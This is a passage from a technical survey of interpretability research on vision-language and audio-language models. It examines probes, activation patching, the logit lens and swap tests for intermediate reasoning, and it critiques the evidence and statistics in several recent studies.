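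The shape of the curve isn't enough, because Juanico and Atienza found similar curves when they clipped the numbers or shifted them all. They therefore also required the effect to pass several controls. The gain disappeared when they scrambled the features, and comparable changes at earlier layers didn't reproduce it. A question about left and right, their negative control, didn't show the same improvement. Two other VLMs showed the same pattern of gain and collapse on the main task, although the gain was smaller in Qwen3-VL-8B.

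Their remaining criterion is that better recall should go with smaller counting errors. They multiply the intervention's effect on recall by the association between recall and counting error. But that association stays between −2.02 and −2.15 across the sweep, even at thresholds that barely change the model. It may simply reflect that crowded photographs are hard both to search and to count. Because the association is always negative, the product is favourable whenever recall rises, so it adds little independent evidence.

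Recall also doesn't penalise false detections. If the intervention makes the model list more boxes, the model may find more real objects without seeing any better, and a left-or-right question wouldn't reveal this. Reporting the share of boxes that are correct at each threshold would test that explanation.

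## Audio-visual models: two studies of the same model

A model that captions a video "a dog is barking" may have used the sound of the bark or only the image of the dog. It is hard to tell which, because the picture and soundtrack support the same answer in most videos. Speech recordings without a picture avoid this problem, and tests on them already show a large gap between what probes can read from models and what the models answer.

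### Tone of voice without a picture

*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models register how a person speaks as well as what the person says. It uses the Expresso recordings, in which speakers read the same sentences in seven styles: default, enunciated, happy, sad, confused, laughing and whispering. The words therefore can't reveal the style, and a model that uses only the words should be right about one time in seven, or 14.3 per cent.

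The recordings come from only four speakers. The researchers trained each linear probe on three speakers and tested it on the fourth, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a voice from training. At each layer, the probe received the average of the states at the audio positions. To get the models' own answers, the researchers asked them what the person was saying and what the tone was. Whisper only transcribes speech, so it gave no answers about tone.

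| Model | Probe, best encoder layer | Probe, last layer tested | Model's answer | Sentences given one tone in all seven styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v2 | 83% | 82% | – | – |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 82% | 79% | 19.7% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 85% | 74% | 53.7% | 0.6% |
| Chroma-4B | 85% | 60% | 22.6% | 19.9% |

Some of the gap comes from the scoring. The researchers sorted the answers into tones by keyword, and their list has no keyword for "enunciated". Qwen2.5-Omni sometimes called sad speech "sleepy", which is a fair description of slow, quiet speech but was counted as wrong. Vocabulary can't explain the whole gap, though, because the prompt offered "whispering" as an example and Qwen2-Audio still recognised only 1.2 per cent of the whispered clips, compared with 93.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-Omni.

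The style stays slightly more readable up to the last layer in Qwen2-Audio than in Qwen2.5-Omni, but Qwen2-Audio's answers depend on the style far less. The states at audio positions after the last layer can't affect the answer, so this column shows only what the language model preserved.

To measure what the answers depend on, Koduru and colleagues define a leakage ratio:

$$\frac{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, x)}{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, x) + \mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, e)}$$

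Here $\hat t$ is the tone the model reports, $x$ is the sentence and $e$ is the true style. NMI is normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated quantities and 1 when each determines the other. For Qwen2-Audio, the reported tone has an NMI of 0.2335 with the sentence and 0.0056 with the style, so the ratio is 0.977. The ratio is 0.844 for Chroma and 0.272 for Qwen2.5-Omni. The researchers call Qwen2-Audio and Chroma content-driven and Qwen2.5-Omni acoustic-driven.

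The ratio is biased towards content because there are far more sentences than styles, and even random answers would show some association with a long list of sentences. The researchers therefore grouped the sentences into seven clusters by vocabulary and recalculated the ratio. The order of the models stayed the same, but Chroma fell to 0.318, which would move it into the acoustic-driven group. Seven clusters capture the sentences' meaning only roughly, so this version probably understates the influence of content. The association with style alone, which avoids the problem, is 0.374 for Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.047 for Chroma and 0.006 for Qwen2-Audio. By that measure, Chroma does belong with Qwen2-Audio.

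The study doesn't establish where style stops affecting the output. Qwen2-Audio might never move style information from the audio positions to the text positions, or it might move it and then give it too little weight when choosing a word. Activation patching could distinguish these possibilities, but Koduru and colleagues leave it to future work. They did retrain Qwen2-Audio's adapter to make style easier to read and content harder, but the leakage ratio barely changed (0.979). They conclude that no linear adapter can separate style from content. A simpler explanation is that style was already readable before the retraining, since a probe on the original adapter's output was 79 per cent accurate.

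*Represented but Ignored* (2026) uses patching to study prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) in a Qwen model and in Phi-4. Swapping the state at the answer position between recordings at layer 26 or 25 moved the output in the expected direction both ways. The same swap at layer 1 did almost nothing, which is unsurprising because the answer position has had little chance to take in the sound by then. The effect at the later layers shows that prosody reached the answer position and influenced the output, so these models didn't ignore it completely. Swapping the states at all positions sometimes moved the output in the wrong direction. A complete swap should reproduce the model's answer to the donor recording, the one that supplied the states, so perhaps the states of the two recordings didn't line up, or the answer to the donor recording already leaned the wrong way.

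*Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence for emotion. Amplifying the neurons selected for one emotion raised accuracy on that emotion by about 2 to 3 points and left accuracy on the others largely unchanged. The study tested three models, including Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

### A failed probe and a successful repair

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, found a very different pattern in the 28-layer version of Qwen2.5-Omni. Their probes for a speaker's age, gender and emotion did well in layers 0 to 6 of the language model, dropped at layer 7 and ended near chance. In the study by Koduru's team, probe accuracy for speaking style fell only from 81 to 74 per cent over the same layers. Both teams averaged over the audio positions, but Yang's team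 had just 100 clips per category, which is very few for probing states with thousands of dimensions.

Their fine-tuning experiments suggest that the information had survived. They trained the model to adapt its advice to the speaker, for example by telling a child who wants to repair a lamp to ask an adult. The score is 1 if every reply suits the speaker, and each reply suited to the wrong kind of speaker counts as −1. Treating everyone as a child would therefore score about 0. The original model scored 0.010 for age, and training only layers 20 to 27 raised this to 0.575. Since the lower layers were frozen, the states entering layer 20 must have contained the speaker's age in some form, perhaps at text positions, which the probes didn't read. The best results came from training layers 0 to 14.

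Fixing a fault by training one part of a model doesn't show that the fault was in that part. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) reports that four models answered 77 to 97 per cent of questions correctly from sound alone but tended to follow text that contradicted the sound. Training the adapter on such contradictory examples increased this tendency by 26.5 per cent, while training the language model reduced it by 23.9 per cent. The paper takes this as a sign that the fault lies in the language model. But a language model has far more layers to adjust and might learn to compensate for a weak signal from the adapter.

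### Captions for videos with the wrong soundtrack

Selvakumar and colleagues studied sound together with the picture, using 500 clips from AudioCaps, a collection of YouTube videos with human descriptions of the sounds. They left 250 clips unchanged and gave the other 250 soundtracks that matched the picture as little as possible. For example, they paired a video of a dog chasing a chicken with the sound of typing. They built this set because existing tests contained too little conflict between sound and picture. On the part of *AVHBench* (2024) where the picture is meant to mislead models about the sound, accuracy was slightly higher with the picture (75.6 per cent) than without it (73.0 per cent).

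Qwen2.5-Omni 3B described what it saw and heard in each video, and a second language model judged how well each caption matched the human description of the sounds. The captions scored an average of 60 per cent for the original videos and 23 per cent for the mismatched ones. A preference for pictures is common in models of this kind. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) found that when text, picture and sound all disagreed, every model followed the sound less than 21 per cent of the time.

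The researchers then applied the logit lens at the audio positions. In the last five layers, many of the top words named sources of sound, such as "drill" and "horse", and some were in Chinese. The judge found 61.4 per cent of the described sounds among these words, including sounds that the caption left out. For MiniCPM-o 2.6, the figure was 75.4 per cent, compared with a caption score of 22.1 per cent. For VideoLLaMA 2.1, it was 59.9 per cent, compared with 34.1 per cent.

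Finally, they stopped the generated tokens from attending to the sound or to the picture, nine layers at a time, while the model described only what it heard. For mismatched videos, blocking the sound in the final layers lowered the audio score by up to about half, while blocking the picture there raised it by about half. They conclude that the deep layers favour vision and suppress sound.

That improvement could come from captions mentioning more real sounds or inventing fewer. The judge deducts marks for invented sounds, so a caption that stops mentioning barking scores higher even if it doesn't mention typing. In one example from VideoLLaMA 2.1, the caption did switch to typing, so at least some of the recovery involved the real sound, though the caption also claimed that the video showed a person typing. Separate scores for real and invented sounds would show how much each change contributed.

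Selvakumar and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from training on images, because the model's captions resemble those of a related VLM, Qwen2.5-VL. When they gave Qwen2.5-VL the picture and the caption so far, its top three predictions included the caption's next word for 85 per cent of the words about sounds. But the caption so far can make these words easy to predict without the picture, as with "flying" after "the sound of a helicopter". Half of the videos also had their natural soundtracks, so "barking" would be predictable from the picture even if the audio-visual model had detected the bark in the audio. A stricter test would use only the videos with mismatched soundtracks and only the first word that names each sound.

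### What the 61.4 per cent measures

In an ordinary video, the word "dog" might appear at an audio position because that position had drawn on the picture. The mismatched soundtracks rule out this objection to the 61.4 per cent figure, because a picture of a dog is unlikely to produce the word "typing".

The comparison with 23 per cent is much weaker, because the two figures measure different things. The first is recall, or how many of the real sounds appear somewhere among the decoded words. The second also penalises invented content and missing detail. A ten-second clip has about 250 audio positions, so the last five layers alone give 1,250 top words. A list that long can include the right word along with hundreds of wrong ones, and a caption containing all of them would have high recall but a very low fidelity score.

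Common sounds may also match by chance. If many descriptions mention a man speaking, a list with "man" and "speak" will fit many clips. The study doesn't report the natural baseline, which is to judge each list against the description of a different clip. If that baseline were 40 per cent, only about 21 points of the result would be specific to the clip. In addition, the human raters who validated the judge scored captions, not lists of decoded words.

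The words can influence the caption only if they appear before the last layer. The 3B model has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35, so a word that becomes readable after layer 31 can influence the caption through attention in layers 32 to 35, but one that appears only after layer 35 can't. The audio score drops when generated tokens can't attend to the sound, which suggests that information can still reach the caption through these late layers. It doesn't show that the attention heads retrieve the same part of the state that the lens decodes. The last layers prepare every state for predicting a word, including states at audio positions, whose predictions the model never uses. "Typing" may therefore be a by-product of this preparation, while the caption depends on information about the sound that was present much earlier in a form the lens can't read.

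### Multiple-choice questions with natural soundtracks

Suharitdamrong and colleagues studied the same 3B model using multiple-choice questions with four options. One question is what a man in blue says right before putting on a red jacket. The model needs the video to find the moment and the audio to identify the words.

Attention from the last prompt position to the video fell through most of the network, then jumped at layer 31. The jump came from a few tokens, mostly the first in each frame, whose states had very large values in the same three dimensions as the attention sink in the system prompt. As described earlier, blocking all text from attending to audio and video in layers 31 to 35 left accuracy almost unchanged, at about 42 per cent. The researchers conclude that no audio-visual information reaches the answer through those layers.

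They traced the earlier route with knockouts in windows of seven layers, using only questions that the model answered correctly. Information passes between the sound and the picture in the early-to-middle layers, and then from both to the question tokens. Most of it collects at the letter of the correct option and passes from there to the last position in the late layers. How much each source contributes depends on the question. For questions about what someone said, blocking the flow of information from the video to the question lowered the answer's probability by about 10 per cent. The model also used the sound for these questions. For questions about visible actions, it relied mainly on the video.

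The researchers also removed tokens that no longer seemed necessary. They deleted all audio and video tokens after layer 26, and all the words of the question except the answer options after layer 29. On 1,047 questions from another benchmark, WorldSense, accuracy went from 45.75 to 46.23 per cent. Overall accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change, and here it rose on some types of question and fell on others. But many types have only 20 to 60 questions, so most of these shifts amount to one or two answers.

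### When sound and picture give the same answer

When sound and picture provide the same information, blocking only one of them can make it look unimportant. Suppose a model writes "barking" for 90 per cent of dog videos, 88 per cent when we block the sound, 86 per cent when we block the picture and 5 per cent when we block both. The model almost never writes the word without at least one source, but blocking either one alone lowers the rate by only 2 or 4 percentage points.

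Something like this probably happened with the original AudioCaps soundtracks. Blocking either the sound or the picture lowered the score for describing sounds by only about 10 per cent. Selvakumar and colleagues recognise that each source compensates for the other, and they use the mismatched soundtracks to prevent this. They don't report results for blocking both sources together. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that blocking both from the question tokens in the middle layers greatly reduced the answer's probability in every category, while blocking both from the last position had almost no effect.

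Swapping the soundtracks removes the redundancy between sound and picture but makes them conflict. When we block the picture of the dog, we therefore remove both a source of information and the reason for the wrong answer. It would help to add a third kind of video, in which the picture neither shows nor contradicts the source of the sound, such as an empty room with someone typing next door. Such clips are rare in natural collections, and using a blank screen instead would give the model an unusual input.

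Attention between video and audio tokens creates another problem. The video tokens come first in each chunk, so the audio tokens can take in visual information, and this mattered for questions about speech in the multiple-choice study. Blocking the video tokens may therefore leave some visual information available through the audio tokens, and blocking the audio tokens also removes some visual information.

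### How far the two studies conflict

Taken at face value, the two studies' conclusions contradict each other. One finds that information from the sound and picture enters the output in the deepest layers, and the other finds that none of it passes through those layers. However, the experiments differ in several ways.

| | Captioning study | Multiple-choice study |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A free description | One letter |
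| Soundtracks | Half natural, half mismatched | Natural |
| Positions blocked from attending | Generated tokens | Question tokens, last prompt token or all text |
| Layers blocked | Sliding windows of nine | Sliding windows of seven; 31 to 35 as a block |
| Videos or questions used | All | Correctly answered only for sliding windows; all for the late block |
| Measure | Judge's score | Letter's probability, or accuracy |

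The number of layers doesn't explain the disagreement. A nine-layer window centred on layer 31 covers layers 27 to 35, the same layers from which the other team deleted the audio and video tokens. That deletion should have harmed the multiple-choice answers if they depended on access to the sound and picture in these late layers.

Redundancy between sound and picture doesn't explain it either, because blocking or deleting both together still had almost no effect on multiple-choice accuracy. The restriction to correct answers doesn't explain it, because it didn't apply to the late block or the deletions. It does affect the sliding-window results. If the picture misleads the model about a sound, the answer will often be wrong, so a sample of correct answers leaves out many of the cases in which blocking the picture might help. Such cases are also rarer with natural soundtracks. The multiple-choice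 study therefore hasn't tested the claim that vision suppresses sound when the two conflict, and it lists mismatched videos as a next step.

The type of output is a more likely explanation. A multiple-choice prompt lists the possible answers, so the model can compare them with the video in the middle layers and choose a letter. The prompt "Describe what you hear" lists no answers, and the model has to produce dozens of words about sounds the prompt doesn't name, so the generated tokens plausibly attend to the audio and video tokens again for details. A caption can also amplify a small effect, because once the model has written "helicopter", the next words are likely to describe a helicopter.

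Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the apparent integration in captions may reflect attention to sinks, although they add that captions may use a different route. The sinks could account for high attention to video in the last five layers. But in the captioning study, the generated tokens' attention to video rose from about layer 15, and the sinks appear only at layer 31. Sinks in the video also don't explain why blocking the sound made the captions worse.

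The video sinks might, however, contribute to the improvement from blocking the video. Suppose a head gives 40 per cent of its attention weight to video sinks, 3 per cent to the sound and 57 per cent to text. Blocking the video raises the sound's share to 5 per cent. The sound would then have more influence even if the sinks had contributed no visual information.

### An experiment to decide between them

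The deciding experiment would test both kinds of output on the same videos. It could combine each of two pictures, a dog and a keyboard, with each of two soundtracks, barking and typing, so that each sound occurs once with a matching picture and once with a conflicting one. In *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026), training on such a full set of combinations raised the share of answers that followed the sound from 42.8 to 61.3 per cent on 510 conflicts. Training on conflicts in only one direction raised it to 45.1 per cent.

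For each video, the researcher asks the model for a description of the sounds and, separately, for a choice among four sounds in random order. To avoid relying on the judge, and to keep early errors in a caption from leading to later ones, she also has the model continue from a fixed opening, "I can hear", and compares the probabilities of "typing" and "barking". She includes every video and reports right and wrong answers separately.

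She then intervenes in layers 27 to 35 in three ways. First, she blocks all the video tokens. Second, she blocks only the sinks and, as a control, an equal number of other video tokens. Third, she leaves attention unchanged and replaces the states at the audio positions with states from a run with the same picture but the other soundtrack. The table shows what three accounts predict for a picture of a dog with the sound of typing.

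| Late intervention | Vision suppresses sound, whatever the task | Late effects come only from sinks | The route depends on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block all video, caption | "Typing" rises | "Typing" rises | "Typing" rises |
| Block all video, multiple choice | "Typing" rises | Little change | Little change |
| Block only the sinks, caption | Little change | "Typing" rises | Little change |
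| Swap the audio states, caption | "Typing" falls | Little change | "Typing" falls |
| Swap the audio states, multiple choice | "Typing" falls | Little change | Little change |

The first row repeats the existing result, so it can't settle the question. The swap is the most useful test because it doesn't redistribute attention weight. It also directly tests whether the caption depends on information at the audio positions after the sound words have begun to appear there. She can begin the swap at successively later layers to see when that information stops affecting the caption.

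Token order also needs a control. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) tests conflicts between sound and text, running each one in both orders. Testing both orders of sound and picture within each chunk would show whether the picture has an advantage because the audio positions can attend to it. Qwen2.5-Omni always receives the picture first, so the researcher would have to check that it can still process input in the reversed order.

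### The same difference in vision-language models

On multiple-choice questions, information takes a route much like the one Zhang and colleagues found in LLaVA, from the picture to the question and then to the last position. The transfer seems to finish later in the audio-visual model, although the two studies used different tasks. LLaVA-v1.6-13B did not need its image tokens in the last 20 of its 40 layers, while the audio-visual study deleted them in only the last 9 of 36.

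The question may collect the information because it comes last, which is plausible because the causal mask lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Suharitdamrong and colleagues also gave the model four candidate pictures or sounds, then a question, then a reference item to match with one of the candidates. Information then flowed from the candidates and the question to the reference, and from the reference and the option letters to the last position.

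VLMs also have a direct route like the one in the captioning study. In Salazar and colleagues' patching experiments, Qwen3-VL-4B used this route to name objects, but listing the possible answers in the prompt made it use the text tokens. The route changed with the wording of the prompt even without audio. This favours the third account, in which the model makes the decision at the text tokens when the prompt lists options, and at the tokens that generate the answer when the prompt asks for a description.

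## From used information to claims about reasoning

A model may use the banana's colour only to name that colour. The claim that the model reasons, the last of the four set out at the start, also requires the answer to depend on an intermediate result.

Suppose we show a model a black-and-white photograph of a banana and ask for the fruit's usual colour. The model might identify the fruit and then recall its colour, or it might have learned a direct link between long curved shapes and the word "yellow". Either way, it answers "yellow", and a probe might find "banana" in its hidden states.

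### Swapping an intermediate result

If a model first computes an intermediate result $m$ and then combines it with $r$, whatever else the last step needs, its answer is $g(m, r)$. The main run has $m_1$ and $r_1$, and a donor run has $m_2$ and $r_2$. If the model works in these two steps, replacing $m_1$ with $m_2$ in the main run should give the answer $g(m_2, r_1)$. The researcher works out this answer before making the swap.

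| Run | Fruit ($m$) | Question ($r$) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Banana | Usual colour? | Yellow |
| Donor | Strawberry | First letter? | S |
| Main, with the donor's fruit | Strawberry | Usual colour? | Red |

Neither run gives "red" on its own, so the swap can't have produced it by copying a finished answer. That would have been possible if the donor run's question had also been about colour.

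The swap also has to be narrow. Replacing all the image tokens in the first layer amounts to showing the model a strawberry, and a model with only direct links from shapes to colours would pass that test too. The researcher needs to replace something that carries the fruit's identity but not its shape, such as a direction in the hidden state at a text position. The problems with patching described earlier still apply.

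The best-known example comes from a text-only model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". They split the model's activity into learned features, many of which they could label, and found a group of features for Texas between those for Dallas and those that promote the word "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in features for other places, including the Byzantine Empire, also produced the matching capitals.

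This is good evidence that the answer passed through a representation of the state. The test is less strict than the fruit test, because the donor prompt also asked for a capital, so "Sacramento" was already the answer to the donor prompt. The researchers swapped only the features for the state, not those for the answer, which makes simple copying less likely, but a donor prompt about California's largest city would have ruled out copying. They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin that operated alongside the two-step route, so "the model reasons in two steps" describes only part of what happened. They report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

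Newer text-only studies don't always test a prediction this specific. For example, the 2026 paper *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* tests whether a copied state helps, but not whether a state with different content produces a different answer that was chosen in advance.

### Stages inferred from probe curves

Many claims about reasoning in vision-language models are made without a swap. In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Yu and Lee (2025) use only probes to divide the layers of three VLMs into stages. They showed the models photographs of dogs, asked whether the image showed an animal, and told them to answer yes or no. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the dog's breed from the state at the last position. They then changed the question and measured how far the accuracy of the same probes fell.

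They made three kinds of change to the question. The first only reworded it, for example by replacing "image" with "picture". The second replaced "animal" with "plane", so that the right answer became "no". The third asked for 1 or 0 instead of yes or no. They kept only photographs for which the model gave the expected answer to both versions of the question.

In LLaVA-1.5, which has 32 layers, they found four stages:

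| Layers | What the probes did | Yu and Lee's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Accuracy hardly depended on the question | Visual grounding |
| 5–11 | Accuracy fell even after small rewordings | Combining picture and wording |
| 12–15 | Accuracy rose again for the 1-or-0 version | Reasoning |
| 16 onwards | Accuracy fell for 1-or-0, stayed low for "plane" and recovered for rewordings | Preparing the answer |

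The curves show how the state at the last position changes, but they are far from enough to justify the labels in the last column. The models don't need the breed to decide whether a dog is an animal, so a layer where the breed is easy to read may not be a layer where they work out their answer.

Yu and Lee also trained every probe on a single wording, so a drop in accuracy doesn't mean that the breed became harder to decode. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 for a poodle and −1 for a beagle, and the probe outputs "poodle" whenever the number is above 0. If a new wording adds 3 to that number, it becomes 4 for poodles and 2 for beagles. The probe then labels every dog a poodle, and its accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent, although the values for the two breeds are as far apart as before.

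Shifts of this kind could explain all the curves without a reasoning stage. The last token of the prompt is the same in every version, so its state can't reflect the new wording until attention brings it in, which would explain the stable accuracy in the first few layers. Suppose the wording then shifts the state by 3 at layer 8, this shift fades to nothing by layer 15, and the word the model is about to write starts to shift the state after that. With the 1-or-0 question, accuracy would rise until layer 15 and then fall, as it did. Accuracy would recover for rewordings, where the next word is still "yes", and stay low for "plane", where the next word is "no".

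To test this account, a researcher could subtract each wording's average state before applying the probe, or train the probe on several wordings at once. If the drops in the middle layers then disappeared, they would have reflected only a shift in the states. To support a claim about reasoning, the researcher would have to intervene on the states, for instance by swapping the representation of "animal" for that of "plane" at layers 12 to 15 and testing the prediction that the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

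Yu and Lee found similar curves in LLaVA-Next, while in Qwen2-VL the supposed reasoning stage ran from about layer 10 to layer 20. They attribute the difference to the underlying language model's architecture. But Qwen2-VL also differs from the LLaVA models in how it encodes images and in its training data, so comparing three models can't separate these causes.

### Every fact right and the selection wrong

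*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* comes closer to testing reasoning, because its task requires a model to combine facts. A picture shows a grid of cards, each listing an item's cost, weight, value, colour, type and compatible items. In the eight-item version, the model has to choose three items that stay within budgets for cost and weight, include a required colour, don't repeat a type too often and are compatible with one another. Only one of the 56 possible sets meets all these constraints.

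When shown one card at a time, Gemma-3-27B read all 8,000 correctly, but it chose the valid set in only 19.75 per cent of the eight-item problems, compared with 1.8 per cent for guessing. Qwen2.5-VL-32B also read every card correctly and chose the valid set 18.5 per cent of the time.

Because reading one card is easier than finding it in a grid, the researchers asked four smaller models the same questions about individual cards while showing them the whole grid. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every question correctly for 362 of the 400 eight-item problems, but chose the valid set in only 5.8 per cent of those 362. In another control, the researchers described the three target cards, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B found them 97.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.25 per cent when it had to choose the set itself. Gemma-3-27B scored only 33.5 per cent when it received the facts as text, so the difficulty is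 not purely visual.

The researchers also tried each group of constraints separately. Fewer constraints leave more valid sets, so the results need a guessing baseline, which follows from the average number of valid sets that they report:

| Constraints | Valid sets out of 56 | Guessing | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and type | 36.3 | 65% | 95.25% |
| Cost and weight | 14.9 | 27% | 49.5% |
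| Compatibility | 3.4 | 6% | 29.75% |
| All | 1 | 1.8% | 13.25% |

The model does better than guessing in every row. The fall from 95 to 13 per cent therefore partly reflects the shrinking number of acceptable answers, as the researchers acknowledge. But the model already performs poorly on cost and weight, or on compatibility alone, so the difficulty doesn't arise only when it has to combine different kinds of constraint.

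Two further experiments suggest that much of the problem comes from having to answer immediately. In the first, the models wrote out the contents of all the cards and an ordinary program searched for the valid set. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on eight-item problems rose from 11.75 to 96.75 per cent. Gemma-3-4B scored only 0.5 per cent this way, mainly because it left cards out. Across all the models, whenever the program found exactly one solution from the written facts, it was correct.

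In the second, Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned in writing before answering, and its score on 195 problems rose from 5.64 to 48.21 per cent. The paper takes the remaining errors as a sign that a large gap persists despite explicit reasoning, but nearly all of them were missing or unreadable answers rather than wrong selections. Only 104 responses (53.33 per cent) contained a final answer in the required format, and 94 of those must have been correct. The readable answers may have come from easier problems, but the experiment gives little evidence that the model still combines facts badly once it can write down its steps.

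### Why the probes don't show a hidden solution

The researchers trained probes on four of the smaller models, not on Gemma-3-27B. The probes predicted which items belonged to the valid set better than they predicted whether the model would answer correctly. On eight-item problems with pictures, the AUROC was 0.685 to 0.729 for membership and 0.521 to 0.611 for correctness. These results do not by themselves show that the models had found the solution and failed to report it.

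The authors decline to draw that conclusion, partly because the probes judge one item at a time. If a probe were right about each item 80 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right in only 17 per cent of problems. The probe may also have learned which cards tend to be in solutions. An expensive item that is compatible with few others is unlikely to be in the solution to any problem, and a classifier could learn this without checking any combinations. Training the same classifier on the cards' raw attributes would show how much of the score comes from such regularities.

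They then tested whether replacing hidden states could correct wrong answers. They took problems that a model solved and altered one card outside the solution so that its item was cheap, light and of the required colour, but incompatible with the others. The valid set therefore stayed the same. They kept the problems in which this decoy led the model to a wrong answer. In the main test, they replaced the hidden states after one layer, at every prompt position, with those from the original problem. As a control, they used states from an unrelated problem with a different solution.

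Qwen2.5-VL-3B had 99 such problems with four items. Replacement after the first of the model's 36 layers repaired 96 per cent of the answers, and the control repaired none. The repair rate was still 88 per cent at layer 24 (counting from zero) but only 3 per cent at layer 27. The range of layers varied between models, and some samples were very small, with only six eight-item problems for Gemma-3-4B.

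The repairs at the first layer can't show that the replaced states contained a solution, because the model had hardly begun to process the problem. Replacing the states at every prompt position in that layer is almost the same as giving the model the original picture, with which it had already answered correctly. At later layers, the states might contain the solution, the facts needed to find it, or something in between, and any of these would produce a repair.

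The sharp drop after layer 24 is also easier to explain by where the model reads the prompt than by where it solves the problem. The model writes some formatting before it names an item, and the researchers never replaced the states at these generated tokens. In the layers below the replacement, those tokens still draw on the altered problem. Once the relevant information has passed from the prompt to those tokens, changing the prompt's states comes too late. The researchers similarly treat the range as a property of the intervention, not as the place where the error begins.

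In the four-item problems, replacing only the image tokens produced nearly all of the effect at the first layer. At layer 24, replacing either the image tokens or the text tokens alone repaired about 37 percentage points more answers than the control did, compared with 88 points for replacing both. By that layer, both sets of tokens apparently contained information relevant to the answer, but the experiment doesn't show what that information was.

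A swap test would need a specific intermediate result to swap. Suppose three items cost 13, 3 and 8, and the question is whether they fit a budget of 26. A model that adds the costs should represent the total, 24, somewhere. If we replace that total with 30 from another problem, the model's answer should change from "yes" to "no". If we also raise the budget in the question to 32, the answer should change back to "yes". A model that had only learned to lean towards "no" when a set contains an expensive item would have no total to swap.

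### Intermediate steps that the answer ignores

Some VLMs are designed to generate a few vectors, called latent visual tokens, as an intermediate step before they answer. Training pushes these vectors to resemble the encoding of the relevant part of the image, and the model then takes them back in as extra input. Researchers often judge the vectors by their cosine similarity to this target, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) tested whether higher similarity goes with better answers.

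One study trained five variants of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the same data and tested them on 191 questions about small details in cluttered pictures. It also trained probes to predict the letter of the correct answer, one set from the state that produces the model's answer and another from the last latent token. Finally, it set the latent tokens to zero and measured the change in accuracy.

| Variant | Cosine | Accuracy | Probe, answer state | Probe, latent token | Change after zeroing |
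|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.555 | 70.2% | 69.1% | 32.5% | −2.6 |
| Noise added during training | 0.556 | 71.7% | 66.0% | 41.9% | −2.6 |
| Similarity target dropped midway | 0.464 | 69.6% | 64.9% | 33.0% | −1.1 |
| Two-stage latents | 0.777 | 57.1% | 50.2% | 35.6% | 0.0 |
| Three-stage latents | 0.769 | 57.1% | 48.7% | 34.6% | +2.1 |

Across the variants, accuracy has a correlation of +0.98 with the probe on the answer state but −0.94 with cosine similarity, so variants with higher cosine similarity tend to be less accurate. The paper says both measures operate on the same hidden states, but cosine similarity describes the latent tokens, while this probe uses the answer state. For the probe on the latent token, the correlation with accuracy is only +0.20.

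The +0.98 is nearly inevitable. The model's output layer reads the answer state to choose a letter, so the state must contain the letter the model is about to write. A probe that recovers this letter will be right about as often as the model is. Zhang, Fang and Liang reject this explanation, partly because the probe on the latent token doesn't track accuracy. But the output layer doesn't read the latent token to choose the letter, so we wouldn't expect that probe to track accuracy.

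The −0.94 correlation depends on a contrast between two groups of variants. The two staged variants have high similarity and low accuracy, while among the other three, higher similarity goes with slightly higher accuracy. The result shows that similarity to the target can rise while answers get worse, but it doesn't establish a general inverse relationship.

The interventions are more informative. Zhang and colleagues zeroed the latent tokens, added noise to them, or replaced them with tokens from another question. None of these changes shifted accuracy by more than 4.2 points, or eight questions. The answers evidently depended very little on the latent tokens that were supposed to support them, presumably because the model could still attend to the picture. The variants differ by about 14 points, so the training must have affected them mainly by changing the rest of the language model.

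Some of the paper's finer distinctions rest on differences too small to trust. It concludes that the baseline's own latent tokens hurt accuracy and the noise-trained variant's help, because replacing them raised the baseline's accuracy by 1.6 points (a net change of three questions) and lowered the variant's by 0.5 points (one question). A count of all the answers that changed would be useful, since gains and losses can cancel.

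The low probe scores on the latent token are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the probes tested for the letter of the right option. Always choosing the most common letter would be right 37 per cent of the time, so most of the variants' probes found nothing useful about the letter. But a good intermediate step for "What colour is the car?" would contain the car's colour, not the letter. A better probe would test for the colour, and a better swap would use latent tokens from the same scene with a car of another colour and predict which letter the model should now choose.

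### Written reasoning

Many models also write out their reasoning, and readers can easily take this text for a record of how the model reached its answer. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested written reasoning with 3,000 pairs of photographs that differ in one to five details, such as an object's colour, position or presence. The model has to compare the pictures, so it can't rely much on what such scenes usually contain.

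They report that models often notice a difference but describe it wrongly, which they call "seeing but lying". GLM-4.5V scored 92.5 per cent on detecting differences, but only 58.3 per cent of its descriptions matched a real difference. The comparison is uneven, because noticing that something has changed is easier than saying exactly what. The detection score is also unclear. According to the formula in the appendix, it can never be lower than the share of pairs for which the model gives the exact number of differences, but for Qwen2.5-VL-7B the score is 42.8 per cent and the share is 65.0 per cent.

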